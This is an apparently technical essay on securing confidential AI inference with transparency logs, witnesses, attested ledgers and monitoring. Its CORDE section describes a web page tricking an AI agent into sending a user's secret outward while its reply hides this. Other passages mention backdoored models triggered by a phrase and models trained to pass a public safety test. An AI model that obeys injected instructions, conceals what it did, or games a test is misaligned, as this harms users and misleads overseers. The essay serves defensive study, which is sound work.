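A witness outage delays new releases but needn't affect users, because existing signatures remain valid. The maintainer of GNU inetutils, a set of networking tools, raised this point while drafting a 3-of-5 rule, and asked why it shouldn't require all five witnesses if all were online at the time of the release. The reply on the Sigsum mailing list was that people would use the same rule to verify the next release, and a single offline witness could then block it. An AI provider with weekly releases could usually wait a few hours for a fourth signature, so it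 has less reason to settle for three.

The derivation counts independent witnesses, and software can get this count wrong. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes such a flaw in sigstore-go, a library for verifying Sigstore signatures. Developers could require proofs from several logs, but the library counted the proofs without checking that they came from different logs, so one compromised log could meet the whole requirement. PT Security's *PT-2026-57022* notes that Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, requires only one log, so the flaw didn't affect it.

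The client must also check the log's identity. An attacker could start a separate log that nobody monitors, put X in it and keep it append-only, and honest witnesses that served this log would sign its checkpoints. A contributor to the Sigsum mailing list gives this as the reason to verify the log's signature as well as the witnesses' signatures.

### What monitors need from witnesses

In the 3-of-5 fork, a monitor sees a public checkpoint signed by witnesses 1, 2 and 5. The checkpoint satisfies the client's rule, but the missing signatures from witnesses 3 and 4 are a warning, since those two could be signing another version of the log. A monitor therefore needs the list of witnesses that clients accept.

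A monitor can also require more signatures than clients do. If the monitor requires signatures from *m* of *n* witnesses and clients require *k*, at least *m* + *k* − *n* witnesses must sign both sides of a fork to deceive both. With five witnesses, a monitor that requires all five signatures raises this number to three, even if clients accept any three. For comparisons with that monitor, this is as strong as the 4-of-5 rule, and an offline witness causes an alert instead of blocking a release. C2SP acknowledges that monitors may need more signatures than clients, but it hasn't settled how they should get them.

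Counting signatures doesn't prevent a rollback against monitors, in which the operator logs X openly but keeps showing monitors an older checkpoint. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) points out that both checkpoints can be properly witnessed, so an investigator could not prove that the log or any witness did anything wrong.

The time in each witness signature addresses this by supplying the date that the three-line checkpoint lacks. Suppose a monitor rejects signatures more than a day old. To keep the monitor on a checkpoint for 105 entries, the operator must have witnesses sign it again every day, but an honest witness that has already signed a checkpoint for 110 entries will refuse. If clients and the monitor both require signatures from four of the five witnesses, at least three witnesses would have to cheat to hold the monitor back for more than a day.

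Clients could apply the same limit to protect themselves from old views, but then the service would depend on the witnesses every day. If two of the five went offline for longer than the limit, every client would refuse to connect.

### Witness networks in 2026

Google's TrustFabric team, which maintains Trillian, has done much of the work of building a public witness network. Its first version, OmniWitness, was software run by volunteers, and the team found it hard to keep the volunteers' software and lists of logs up to date. The next version, ArmoredWitness, is a small hardware device. transparency.dev reports that 15 are in place with trusted custodians around the world, but acknowledges that TrustFabric is the only organisation whose reputation backs them.

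The draft rule for inetutils on the Sigsum mailing list names five witnesses, AW-1 to AW-5, which are all ArmoredWitness devices. Someone who bribed one custodian would get one signature, but a malicious firmware update from the ArmoredWitness team could affect all five witnesses.

Other organisations are joining, though mostly with test systems so far. In spring 2026, transparency.dev listed development and staging witnesses from TrustFabric and described the production one as still in preparation. IPng Networks, a Swiss network operator, was in a similar position in June, according to its *Certificate Transparency*. Geomys warns in *The Navigli Staging Witness* that its witness is fairly likely to run into bugs and that an outage won't page anyone. A client that required signatures from these witnesses would rely on services whose operators don't promise to keep them running.

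Sigsum has gone further, since its clients already enforce witness signatures. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first built-in policy for production use. It accepts two logs and names three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. The file-encryption tool age uses this policy for its releases. Rudberg acknowledges that the three companies share a parent company, so they aren't fully independent. The project plans to add more witnesses under new policy names and never change an existing policy, so that a proof that once passed will keep passing.

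Rekor has code for witnessing, but it isn't clear that anyone enforces it. When version 2 became generally available in October 2025, Sigstore described witnessing as coming soon. Sigstore's *Releases* page lists "Enable log witnessing" among the changes in version 2.0.1, released a month later. NVIDIA describes witnessing as part of version 2, but it explains verification using the log's key and a timestamp authority, without mentioning witness keys. Neither page establishes that the public log's checkpoints carry witness signatures or that any client rejects checkpoints without them. Version 1 is still the default. An AI service that uses Rekor should therefore assume, for now, that its clients depend on Rekor's operator to show everyone the same log.

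A provider that runs its own log doesn't have to wait for Sigstore. Tessera, the library behind Rekor v2, can collect signatures from the public witness network or from witnesses the provider chooses, according to transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here*. The provider would then add the witnesses' keys and the *k*-of-*n* rule to its client. C2SP designed the witness protocol for large numbers of logs that rarely change, and a log of AI releases fits that description well.

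### Stolen witness keys

A thief who copies a witness's key can sign either side of a fork, just as a bribed operator could, but the witness's operator may never know about the theft. According to transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing*, this theft is harder to detect than the theft of a log's key because anyone can compare what a log has signed with the log's contents, but witnesses don't keep a history of the checkpoints they signed.

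ArmoredWitness addresses this by using dedicated hardware with a small attack surface. The hardware and software designs are open, the device verifies each stage of its boot, and its firmware has its own transparency log. Outsiders can rebuild the firmware and compare the result.

A prototype called the confidential witness offers similar protection in Google's cloud. Its software runs in a TEE on an AMD processor, and Google's key-management service holds the signing key. The service signs only for a container whose attested digest matches an approved one. To audit the witness, an outsider looks up the approved digest, checks which source code and build job produced it, reads the code, and confirms that nobody else has permission to use the key. An automated job on GitHub publishes the cloud account's settings and access records, so the outsider doesn't have to rely on the operator's copy.

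An attacker who restored an old copy of the witness's stored checkpoint could get the witness to sign a conflicting one without stealing its key. The prototype therefore puts the witness's storage under the same access rules as its key.

Users of this design rely on AMD and Google more than on the witness's operator, which transparency.dev thinks many people will prefer. But if four of a client's five witnesses used this design, a single failure at Google could let someone forge four signatures, enough for both sides of a fork. The design works better when only one or two witnesses in a varied group use it.

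### Ledgers that run inside TEEs

Witnesses are outsiders who check an operator that is free to sign anything. An attested ledger instead puts the log software and its signing key inside a TEE, where the operator can't alter the software or copy the key. Clients verify the ledger's attestation to confirm that it runs the reviewed software, which signs only one history.

A single machine isn't enough, because a TEE loses its memory in a crash. If the ledger restarted from a copy on disk, the operator could supply an old copy and create a fork. The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), an open-source system from Microsoft, keeps the latest state in the protected memory of several machines, as does Nimble, which is designed to protect confidential cloud services from rollbacks. A new machine must prove by attestation that it runs the expected software before the others share their state and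 keys with it.

With three machines, two must confirm each new entry. Any two pairs share at least one machine, by the same formula as for witnesses (2 × 2 − 3 = 1). So whichever two are running, at least one has the latest entry. An overlap of one is enough here because the hardware is supposed to keep all three machines honest. If two of the three crash, the ledger can't accept new entries.

### Two ledgers that both pass attestation

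CORDE, a research system that Shiina and colleagues presented in November 2026, uses a CCF ledger to record when an AI agent sends user data out of its TEE. Before each web search or other outside request, the agent must record the exact contents, the recipient and a reason. In one demonstration, a web page tricked the agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The agent's reply gave only the café opening hours the user had asked for, but the ledger contained the whole outgoing request.

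Attestation alone doesn't make such a record reliable. A provider can start two copies of the ledger service from the same image. Both report the expected measurement, because a measurement identifies the software and they run the same software. Each also keeps a complete, unaltered history. The provider can then have the agent write to one ledger and let the user read the other. Every attestation and integrity check passes, but the user sees no disclosures.

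CORDE distinguishes the ledgers by their keys:

1. Each ledger generates a new key pair inside its TEE when it first starts. The public key serves as its identity.
2. Each instance of the inference service, which runs the model and the agent, accepts one ledger key at start-up and can't switch to another. It will send records only to that ledger.
3. Before sending a prompt, the user's client verifies the inference service's attestation and asks which ledger key it uses. If this isn't the expected key, the client stops.
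4. When the user later asks for the records, the client verifies them with the same key. The ledger also signs the client's nonce and the number of records that exist for that user, so the provider can't leave out the latest ones.

Saved conversations could have been a way around this, since another instance might reopen one while the user was offline and write to a different ledger. The ledger therefore holds the key that decrypts saved conversations and releases it only to instances bound to that ledger.

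The researchers tested the system on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify to carry out tasks. They ran 723 tasks twice, once with CORDE and once with the same agent in a protected virtual machine that recorded nothing. The model was Qwen3-32B on an NVIDIA H100, and three CCF nodes ran the ledger. The average task took 153.66 seconds without recording and 154.34 seconds with it, an increase of 0.44%. When timed separately, the recording step took 0.80 seconds per task, or 0.52% of the average task time. The agent took identical actions in both runs, though it completed only 13% of the tasks.

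The percentage is low partly because the model was slow, so inference took nearly all the time. If the model were ten times faster, the same 0.8 seconds would add about 5%. The ledger handled about 880 records a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once.

The researchers also compared the records with the requests that reached the simulated services, and all 13,402 matched. To test the defence against split views, they gave the system a different ledger identity from the one the user expected, and the system blocked the traffic. They acknowledge that these tests aren't a formal proof.

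CORDE's solution needs an addition before it can protect a log of releases. A CORDE user only needs to see every record about their own data, so the provider could safely give each customer a separate ledger, but a log of releases has to be the same for everyone. If the provider gave the victim a second ledger's key, the client would find X in that ledger and all its checks would pass, while monitors read the first ledger. Shiina and colleagues' design doesn't cover how to publish the key in a trustworthy way, but they suggest that a separate transparency log could distribute it. The provider could also build the key into the client, but a CORDE ledger that loses too many machines restarts with a new key, and every client would then need an update.

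### Whom the reader has to trust

| | Witnesses | Attested ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted parties | The witness operators, as long as fewer than 2*k* − *n* are dishonest or have lost their keys | The processor's maker, the reviewers of the ledger's code and whoever supplied its key |
| What a provider needs for a fork | Help from at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses, or their keys | A way to break the TEE or forge its attestation, or control over which ledger key clients receive |
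| What stops new entries | More than *n* − *k* witnesses offline | Too few ledger machines running |
| Evidence left by a fork | Two checkpoints that identify the witnesses who signed both | Conflicting records, which may not show how the ledger failed |

A provider can set up an attested ledger on its own, whereas using witnesses requires finding independent ones and keeping them interested. The ledger can also enforce rules about what goes into the log, as Microsoft's Code Transparency Service does. But its guarantee depends on the same kind of hardware that protects the nodes, so the ledger and the nodes' protection can fail together.

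In CORDE, both the ledger and the inference service run on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key can forge a node's attestation and read the prompts that clients send it, and witnesses wouldn't prevent that. The attacker can also pose as a new ledger machine, receive the ledger's keys from the existing machines and sign false histories. Without witnesses, investigators would have no reliable record of which releases or nodes the fleet had used. Witness signatures from ordinary computers wouldn't depend on AMD, so the witnessed history would still be usable as evidence.

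Running the ledger on a different vendor's hardware from the nodes helps preserve the record, because a single hardware break would no longer compromise both the nodes' protection and the ledger. However, the claim about the fleet depends on both remaining secure, so the extra vendor also adds a possible point of failure, as with Apple's two roots of trust.

A provider could also have witnesses sign the attested ledger's checkpoints. To fork that ledger, an attacker would have to break the TEE and get 2*k* − *n* witnesses to sign both sides of the fork. Witnesses sign only for logs whose keys are on their lists, so a second ledger would get no signatures until the witnesses' operators added it. Monitors could watch those lists for ledgers they didn't recognise.

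## Who monitors the log and what they can find

Witnesses don't read the entries they sign for, so the claim about the fleet still depends on its fifth premise, that competent people inspect those entries. Inspecting them involves three jobs.

| Job | What it takes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the log only grows | A saved checkpoint, the current one and a consistency proof | Anyone, with a short script |
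| Spot entries that nobody authorised | Every new entry and a list of what the owner meant to publish | Mainly the owner |
| Judge whether an authorised release is safe | The software, preferably with its source code and a way to run it, and weeks of skilled work | Researchers and auditors who have access |

### Watching Rekor for unauthorised entries

Sigstore's monitoring program, rekor-monitor, does the first two jobs for Rekor. In the example in Sigstore's *Using rekor-monitor to Scan Your Transparency Logs*, it runs every hour on GitHub Actions. An AI provider could use it like this:

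1. The program loads the checkpoint it saved last time, fetches the current one and verifies that the log has only grown in between.
2. It reads the new entries and compares each certificate with a list of identities that the provider supplied. These can be email addresses or the address of the provider's build workflow. For entries signed with a long-lived key, it looks for the key's fingerprint.
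3. If an entry matches, the program opens a GitHub issue or sends an email.
4. It saves the new checkpoint for the next run.

GitHub keeps the saved checkpoint for 14 days by default. If the monitor stops for longer than that, it loses the checkpoint and has to start again like a newly installed client.

The program reports every use of the provider's identity, including legitimate ones, so someone has to compare each alert with the provider's release list. If the provider releases weekly, one alert a week is expected, and a second would need an explanation. An outsider could run the same program and get the same alerts, but would have to guess which releases the provider intended.

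*Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* describes Trail of Bits' work to make rekor-monitor ready for production. The firm added support for Rekor's second version. It also added a check that a trusted authority issued each certificate, which helps users filter the entries. In December 2025 a hosted alert service was only a possible next step, so anyone who wanted alerts had to run their own monitor. Go developers already had such a service, GopherWatch, which notifies subscribers of new module versions.

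If an AI provider runs its own log, only the provider can add entries, so an unauthorised entry would have to come from a rogue employee or someone who had stolen the signing key. The provider's own staff are most likely to recognise such an entry. Their monitoring is good protection against a thief, but it doesn't protect against the provider itself. Outsiders can make one mechanical check on Apple's log without reverse-engineering anything. If an entry is more than 90 days old and has no software to download, Apple has broken its promise to publish it.

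### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

This kind of monitoring can fail badly even at a company that runs transparency logs and sells alerts from them, as Cloudflare's experience with web certificates shows. Cloudflare runs a public service at the network address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission and submitted them to the public logs, where anyone could have found them. Fina later said they were internal tests in which somebody had entered the wrong address.

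Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives the dates:

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 18, 2024 | 0 | Fina issues the first certificate and revokes it 33 minutes later |
| May 24, 2025 | 461 | Fina issues one that stays valid until September |
| September 1, 2025 | 561 | Somebody posts about a suspicious certificate on the forum Hacker News |
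| September 2 and 3, 2025 | 562–563 | Two reports reach Cloudflare's vulnerability programme, and staff misclassify both |
| September 3, 2025 | 563 | Cloudflare's team sees a report on a public mailing list and declares an incident 69 minutes later |
| September 4, 2025 | 564 | Fina revokes the last certificates |

Fina had revoked nine of the twelve by then, some within minutes. Zhang (2025) pointed out in *Incident Report*, a post to a Mozilla mailing list, that the other three were still valid on September 3. Based on the issue and revocation times, at least one certificate was usable for about 144 days, in stretches of 42 and 102 days.

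To impersonate 1.1.1.1, an attacker would also have needed a certificate's private key, a way to intercept traffic, and victims whose devices trusted Fina. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but Apple's, Android's, Mozilla's and Chrome's did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse but acknowledges that it can't verify Fina's statement that the keys never left its control.

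Cloudflare admits to three monitoring failures. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to network addresses rather than domain names. The system also filtered too little for the number of certificates Cloudflare legitimately requests, and the alerts were so noisy that Cloudflare hadn't turned them on for all its domains. A log of AI releases avoids most of this noise, because a monitor can read one new entry a week by hand.

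An AI service has a second advantage if its clients refuse unlisted releases, because the provider can't keep a release out of the log and still have clients accept it. Fina could have left its certificates for 1.1.1.1 out of the logs, since most of the software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, and Cloudflare might never have known. But a backdoored release is harder to spot in a log than a certificate Cloudflare didn't request, because it has the provider's usual signature and looks like any other entry until someone examines the software.

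### Access to the software in three systems

Examining the software takes a lot of work. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), NCC Group's public summary of the review. If every weekly release took that much work, reviewing them all would occupy about 24 people full time. In practice, reviewers would concentrate on what had changed since the last release, which requires access to both versions.

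Apple gives outsiders the most access. Its research software, the Virtual Research Environment, runs on any Mac with an Apple chip and 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple adapted a node's boot process and kernel to run in a virtual machine, but the programs that run on top of the kernel are the same as on a real node. Researchers can modify and debug the software and send prompts to demonstration models.

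Apple also publishes the source code of some components, including the one that creates and checks attestations and the one that filters the logs a node may send out. For the rest, researchers have to work from the compiled programs. Rewards for a successful attack range from $50,000 for an accidental disclosure to $1 million for taking full control of a node remotely. For the machines in Google's data centres, Apple has also promised to publish binaries, provide research tools, and give access to live nodes in a research mode through the bounty programme.

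Outside researchers have also examined the client. For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026), they switched off a built-in protection on a Mac mini and watched the messages between Apple's background programs while the Notes app summarised a text. They traced the request to privatecloudcomputed, the program that enforces the log check, and confirmed that an iPhone running iOS 26.2 used the same implementation. Researchers would have to repeat this work after each phone update.

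Meta decides who can inspect the artifacts behind WhatsApp's Private Processing. It releases those it classes as auditable to eligible researchers. It logs digests of its models and prompts but keeps the models and prompts themselves private. WhatsApp's expiry rules also leave little time for a review. If a base image expires after three weeks, a researcher who needs a month to study it will finish after phones have stopped accepting it. Any flaw they found might still be present in later images, though.

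Google's Private AI Compute, which handles requests too demanding for Pixel phones, gave outsiders the least access of the three when it launched in November 2025. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that Google publishes a digest of each server program before it handles any traffic. But according to Anderson and colleagues, an auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to verify that the running programs matched the digests. In effect, only Google and the auditors it admitted could tell whether someone had compromised a component.

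The log review also turned up weaknesses in the checking procedure itself:

- Google's instructions didn't explain how to tell a genuine endorsement key from an attacker's, so the documented steps would have passed for either.
- The demonstration data skipped the check that an endorsement was in Rekor. Auditors presumably had to do that by hand.
- Some programs appeared to rely on configuration packages that the log didn't track, although these might contain settings that affect security.
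- The verification tool repeated invalid input back to the screen, so an attacker could have made it display a false success message. Google has since fixed this.

A more basic limitation is that the phone doesn't check the log. It encrypts its data using a public key that Google supplies with the client software. An internal Google service holds the private key and uses it on a server's behalf only after Borg Prime, the system that manages all of Google's computing tasks, has checked the server's attestation. This protects users well against a rogue administrator. But if Google as an organisation made Borg Prime approve a server that copied prompts, phones would accept that server even if it had no public log entry.

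Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that process the unencrypted prompts and could build a leak into them. A client that required a log entry would not prevent a hardware leak, but it would force Google to leave public evidence of a software backdoor. At launch, Google planned to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from the client and the server, and to extend its bounty programme to the service.

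| | Apple | WhatsApp | Google, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the node software | Anyone | Eligible researchers | Auditors whom Google admits |
| Can outsiders read the models and prompts? | The tools supply demonstration models | No | Not offered |
| What the client requires | A logged release | A log signature from Cloudflare | Approval by Google's internal systems |

### A flaw in Private Cloud Compute

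Drinor Selmanaj has already used Apple's tools to find a serious flaw, CVE-2026-20685. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), Selmanaj's account of it, traces the flaw to darwin-init, the first ordinary program to run when a node boots. This program has full control of the node, and it downloads and unpacks other software before the usual protections have started.

Each file in an archive has a path that specifies where the file should go. When darwin-init unpacked certain types of archive, it added this path, unchecked, to the name of the destination folder. A path can include two dots, meaning "go up one folder", so a malicious archive could make darwin-init write files elsewhere on the node.

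Two safeguards could have prevented this. One was a function for validating a software package's settings, but it was empty in the source code that Apple published. The other was a digest of each package, which Apple had made optional, so an attacker who supplied the settings could leave it out. Selmanaj's exploit redirected the node's telemetry, including data about its AI processing, to his own server.

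Apple paid him $150,000, the most it offers for an attack from a privileged position on the network. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, is dated May 18, 2026 and lists release 5E290.3 as the fix. Before the fix, every check could have worked as designed, because the flawed code was in the releases Apple had logged.

This discovery is good evidence that access lets outsiders find mistakes, but weaker evidence that they would find a deliberate backdoor, because someone planting one would try to hide it better than an empty function in published code. Finding the flaw also took a long time. MITRE lists all releases before 5E290.3 as affected. If that includes the first public releases in 2024, researchers could have found the flaw more than a year earlier.

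### Models and prompts that outsiders can't read

Inspectors can examine a program if they have a copy of it, but many providers keep their models secret. Logging a secret model's digest is still useful. If the log contains the digest of one model and clients accept no other, the provider can't give a particular journalist an altered model without adding a second digest, which monitors would see. If the log has five valid digests, each user gets one of five models, but the log doesn't show which.

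None of this shows how the model behaves. Husain and Nguyen distinguish identity attestation, which establishes which software is running, from semantic attestation, which would establish how it behaves. If a model's digest is in the log and every user gets that model, every check passes, even if the model gives worse advice on certain subjects or behaves differently when a prompt contains a certain phrase.

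The privacy risk depends on what the code around the model lets it do. If inspectors can confirm that the code only returns the model's output to the user, a secret model can give bad answers but can't easily send the prompt to anyone else. If the model can search the web or use other tools, a secret instruction could make it include the user's details in a search query. Inspectors who can't read the instructions therefore have to examine every channel through which the model could send data out.

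*Attestable Audit*, presented at a workshop in Athens that began on October 31, 2026, proposes a way to learn more about a secret model without publishing it. An earlier example used its method to test source code, but it can also run a benchmark on a file of model weights:

1. The developer gives the weights to an auditing program that runs in a TEE. The program itself must be public, so that others can check what it does.
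2. The program runs a benchmark, such as a test of how well the model resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model reads.
3. The hardware signs a certificate that contains *H*( *H*(weights), test settings, scores ), leaving out some fields that matter only for compiled code.
4. Later, a node loads the weights. Its server software, which is open source, computes their digest and includes it in the node's attestation.
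5. The client compares this digest with the one in the certificate. If they match, the model that will answer the user is the one that earned the scores.

The certificate shows that a specific test gave a specific result. If the test looks for failures by trying many inputs, a good result means only that the test found none. The test settings are public, so a developer could train a model to do well on that test without making it safer in general.

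The paper recommends that a neutral host, such as a cloud company, run the auditing program. It cites an attack that extracts attestation keys from current processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer who ran the audit on its own machine would have the access and the motive to use such an attack to forge a good score.

So far the prototype has tested a Python script, which is much simpler than a language model. It checked the script's syntax and ran a standard security scanner on it in an Intel TEE. It produced a valid signed certificate but did not do the later comparison with a running node.

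### How much data passes before detection

The harm from a bad release depends on how long it handles requests. Let *r* be the number of requests per day, *f* the fraction that nodes with the bad code process, *s* the number of days the provider keeps that code in service, and *d* the number of days from the log entry until clients refuse it. Then

exposed requests = *r* × *f* × min(*s*, *d*)

Take the earlier fleet of 20,000 nodes and assume that it receives a million requests a day. The provider logs a backdoored release and installs it on 500 nodes, which process 2.5% of requests, or 25,000 a day. Under a 90-day publication limit like Apple's, the discovery might go like this:

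- **Day 0:** The provider logs the release and starts the nodes. Within an hour, monitors see a new entry with the right signature and have no reason to object.
- **Day 7:** The next weekly release replaces it. The provider can keep the backdoor or remove it.
- **Day 90:** The provider publishes the software at the last permitted moment.
- **Day 120:** A researcher finds the backdoor after an assumed 30 days of work.
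- **Day 121:** Clients refuse every release that contains it.

The table compares this case with a faster and a slower one. The first row assumes that a thief logs a release, an hourly monitor detects it, and clients take another 24 hours to refuse it. Those 24 hours are roughly the longest delay under WhatsApp's revocation rules. The last row uses the 564 days between the first certificate for 1.1.1.1 and the final revocations.

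| Case | Days in use | Exposed requests, 500 nodes | Exposed requests, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised release, hourly monitor | 1.04 | 26,000 | 1.04 million |
| Authorised backdoor, removed after a week | 7 | 175,000 | 7 million |
| Authorised backdoor, kept until discovery | 121 | 3.0 million | 121 million |
| Discovery as slow as for 1.1.1.1 | 564 | 14.1 million | 564 million |

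These figures count only the requests that the bad nodes process. An attacker who also copied requests on their way to other nodes could read up to 64% of all traffic, as calculated earlier for the same 500 machines.

Publishing the software on the day of the log entry would cut the third case from 121 days to 31, and the number of exposed requests on 500 nodes from 3.0 million to 775,000. It wouldn't help in the second case, where the provider removes the backdoor after a week and the researcher still needs 30 days to find it. The researcher could then prove what the provider had done, but 175,000 requests would already have gone through the backdoored nodes.
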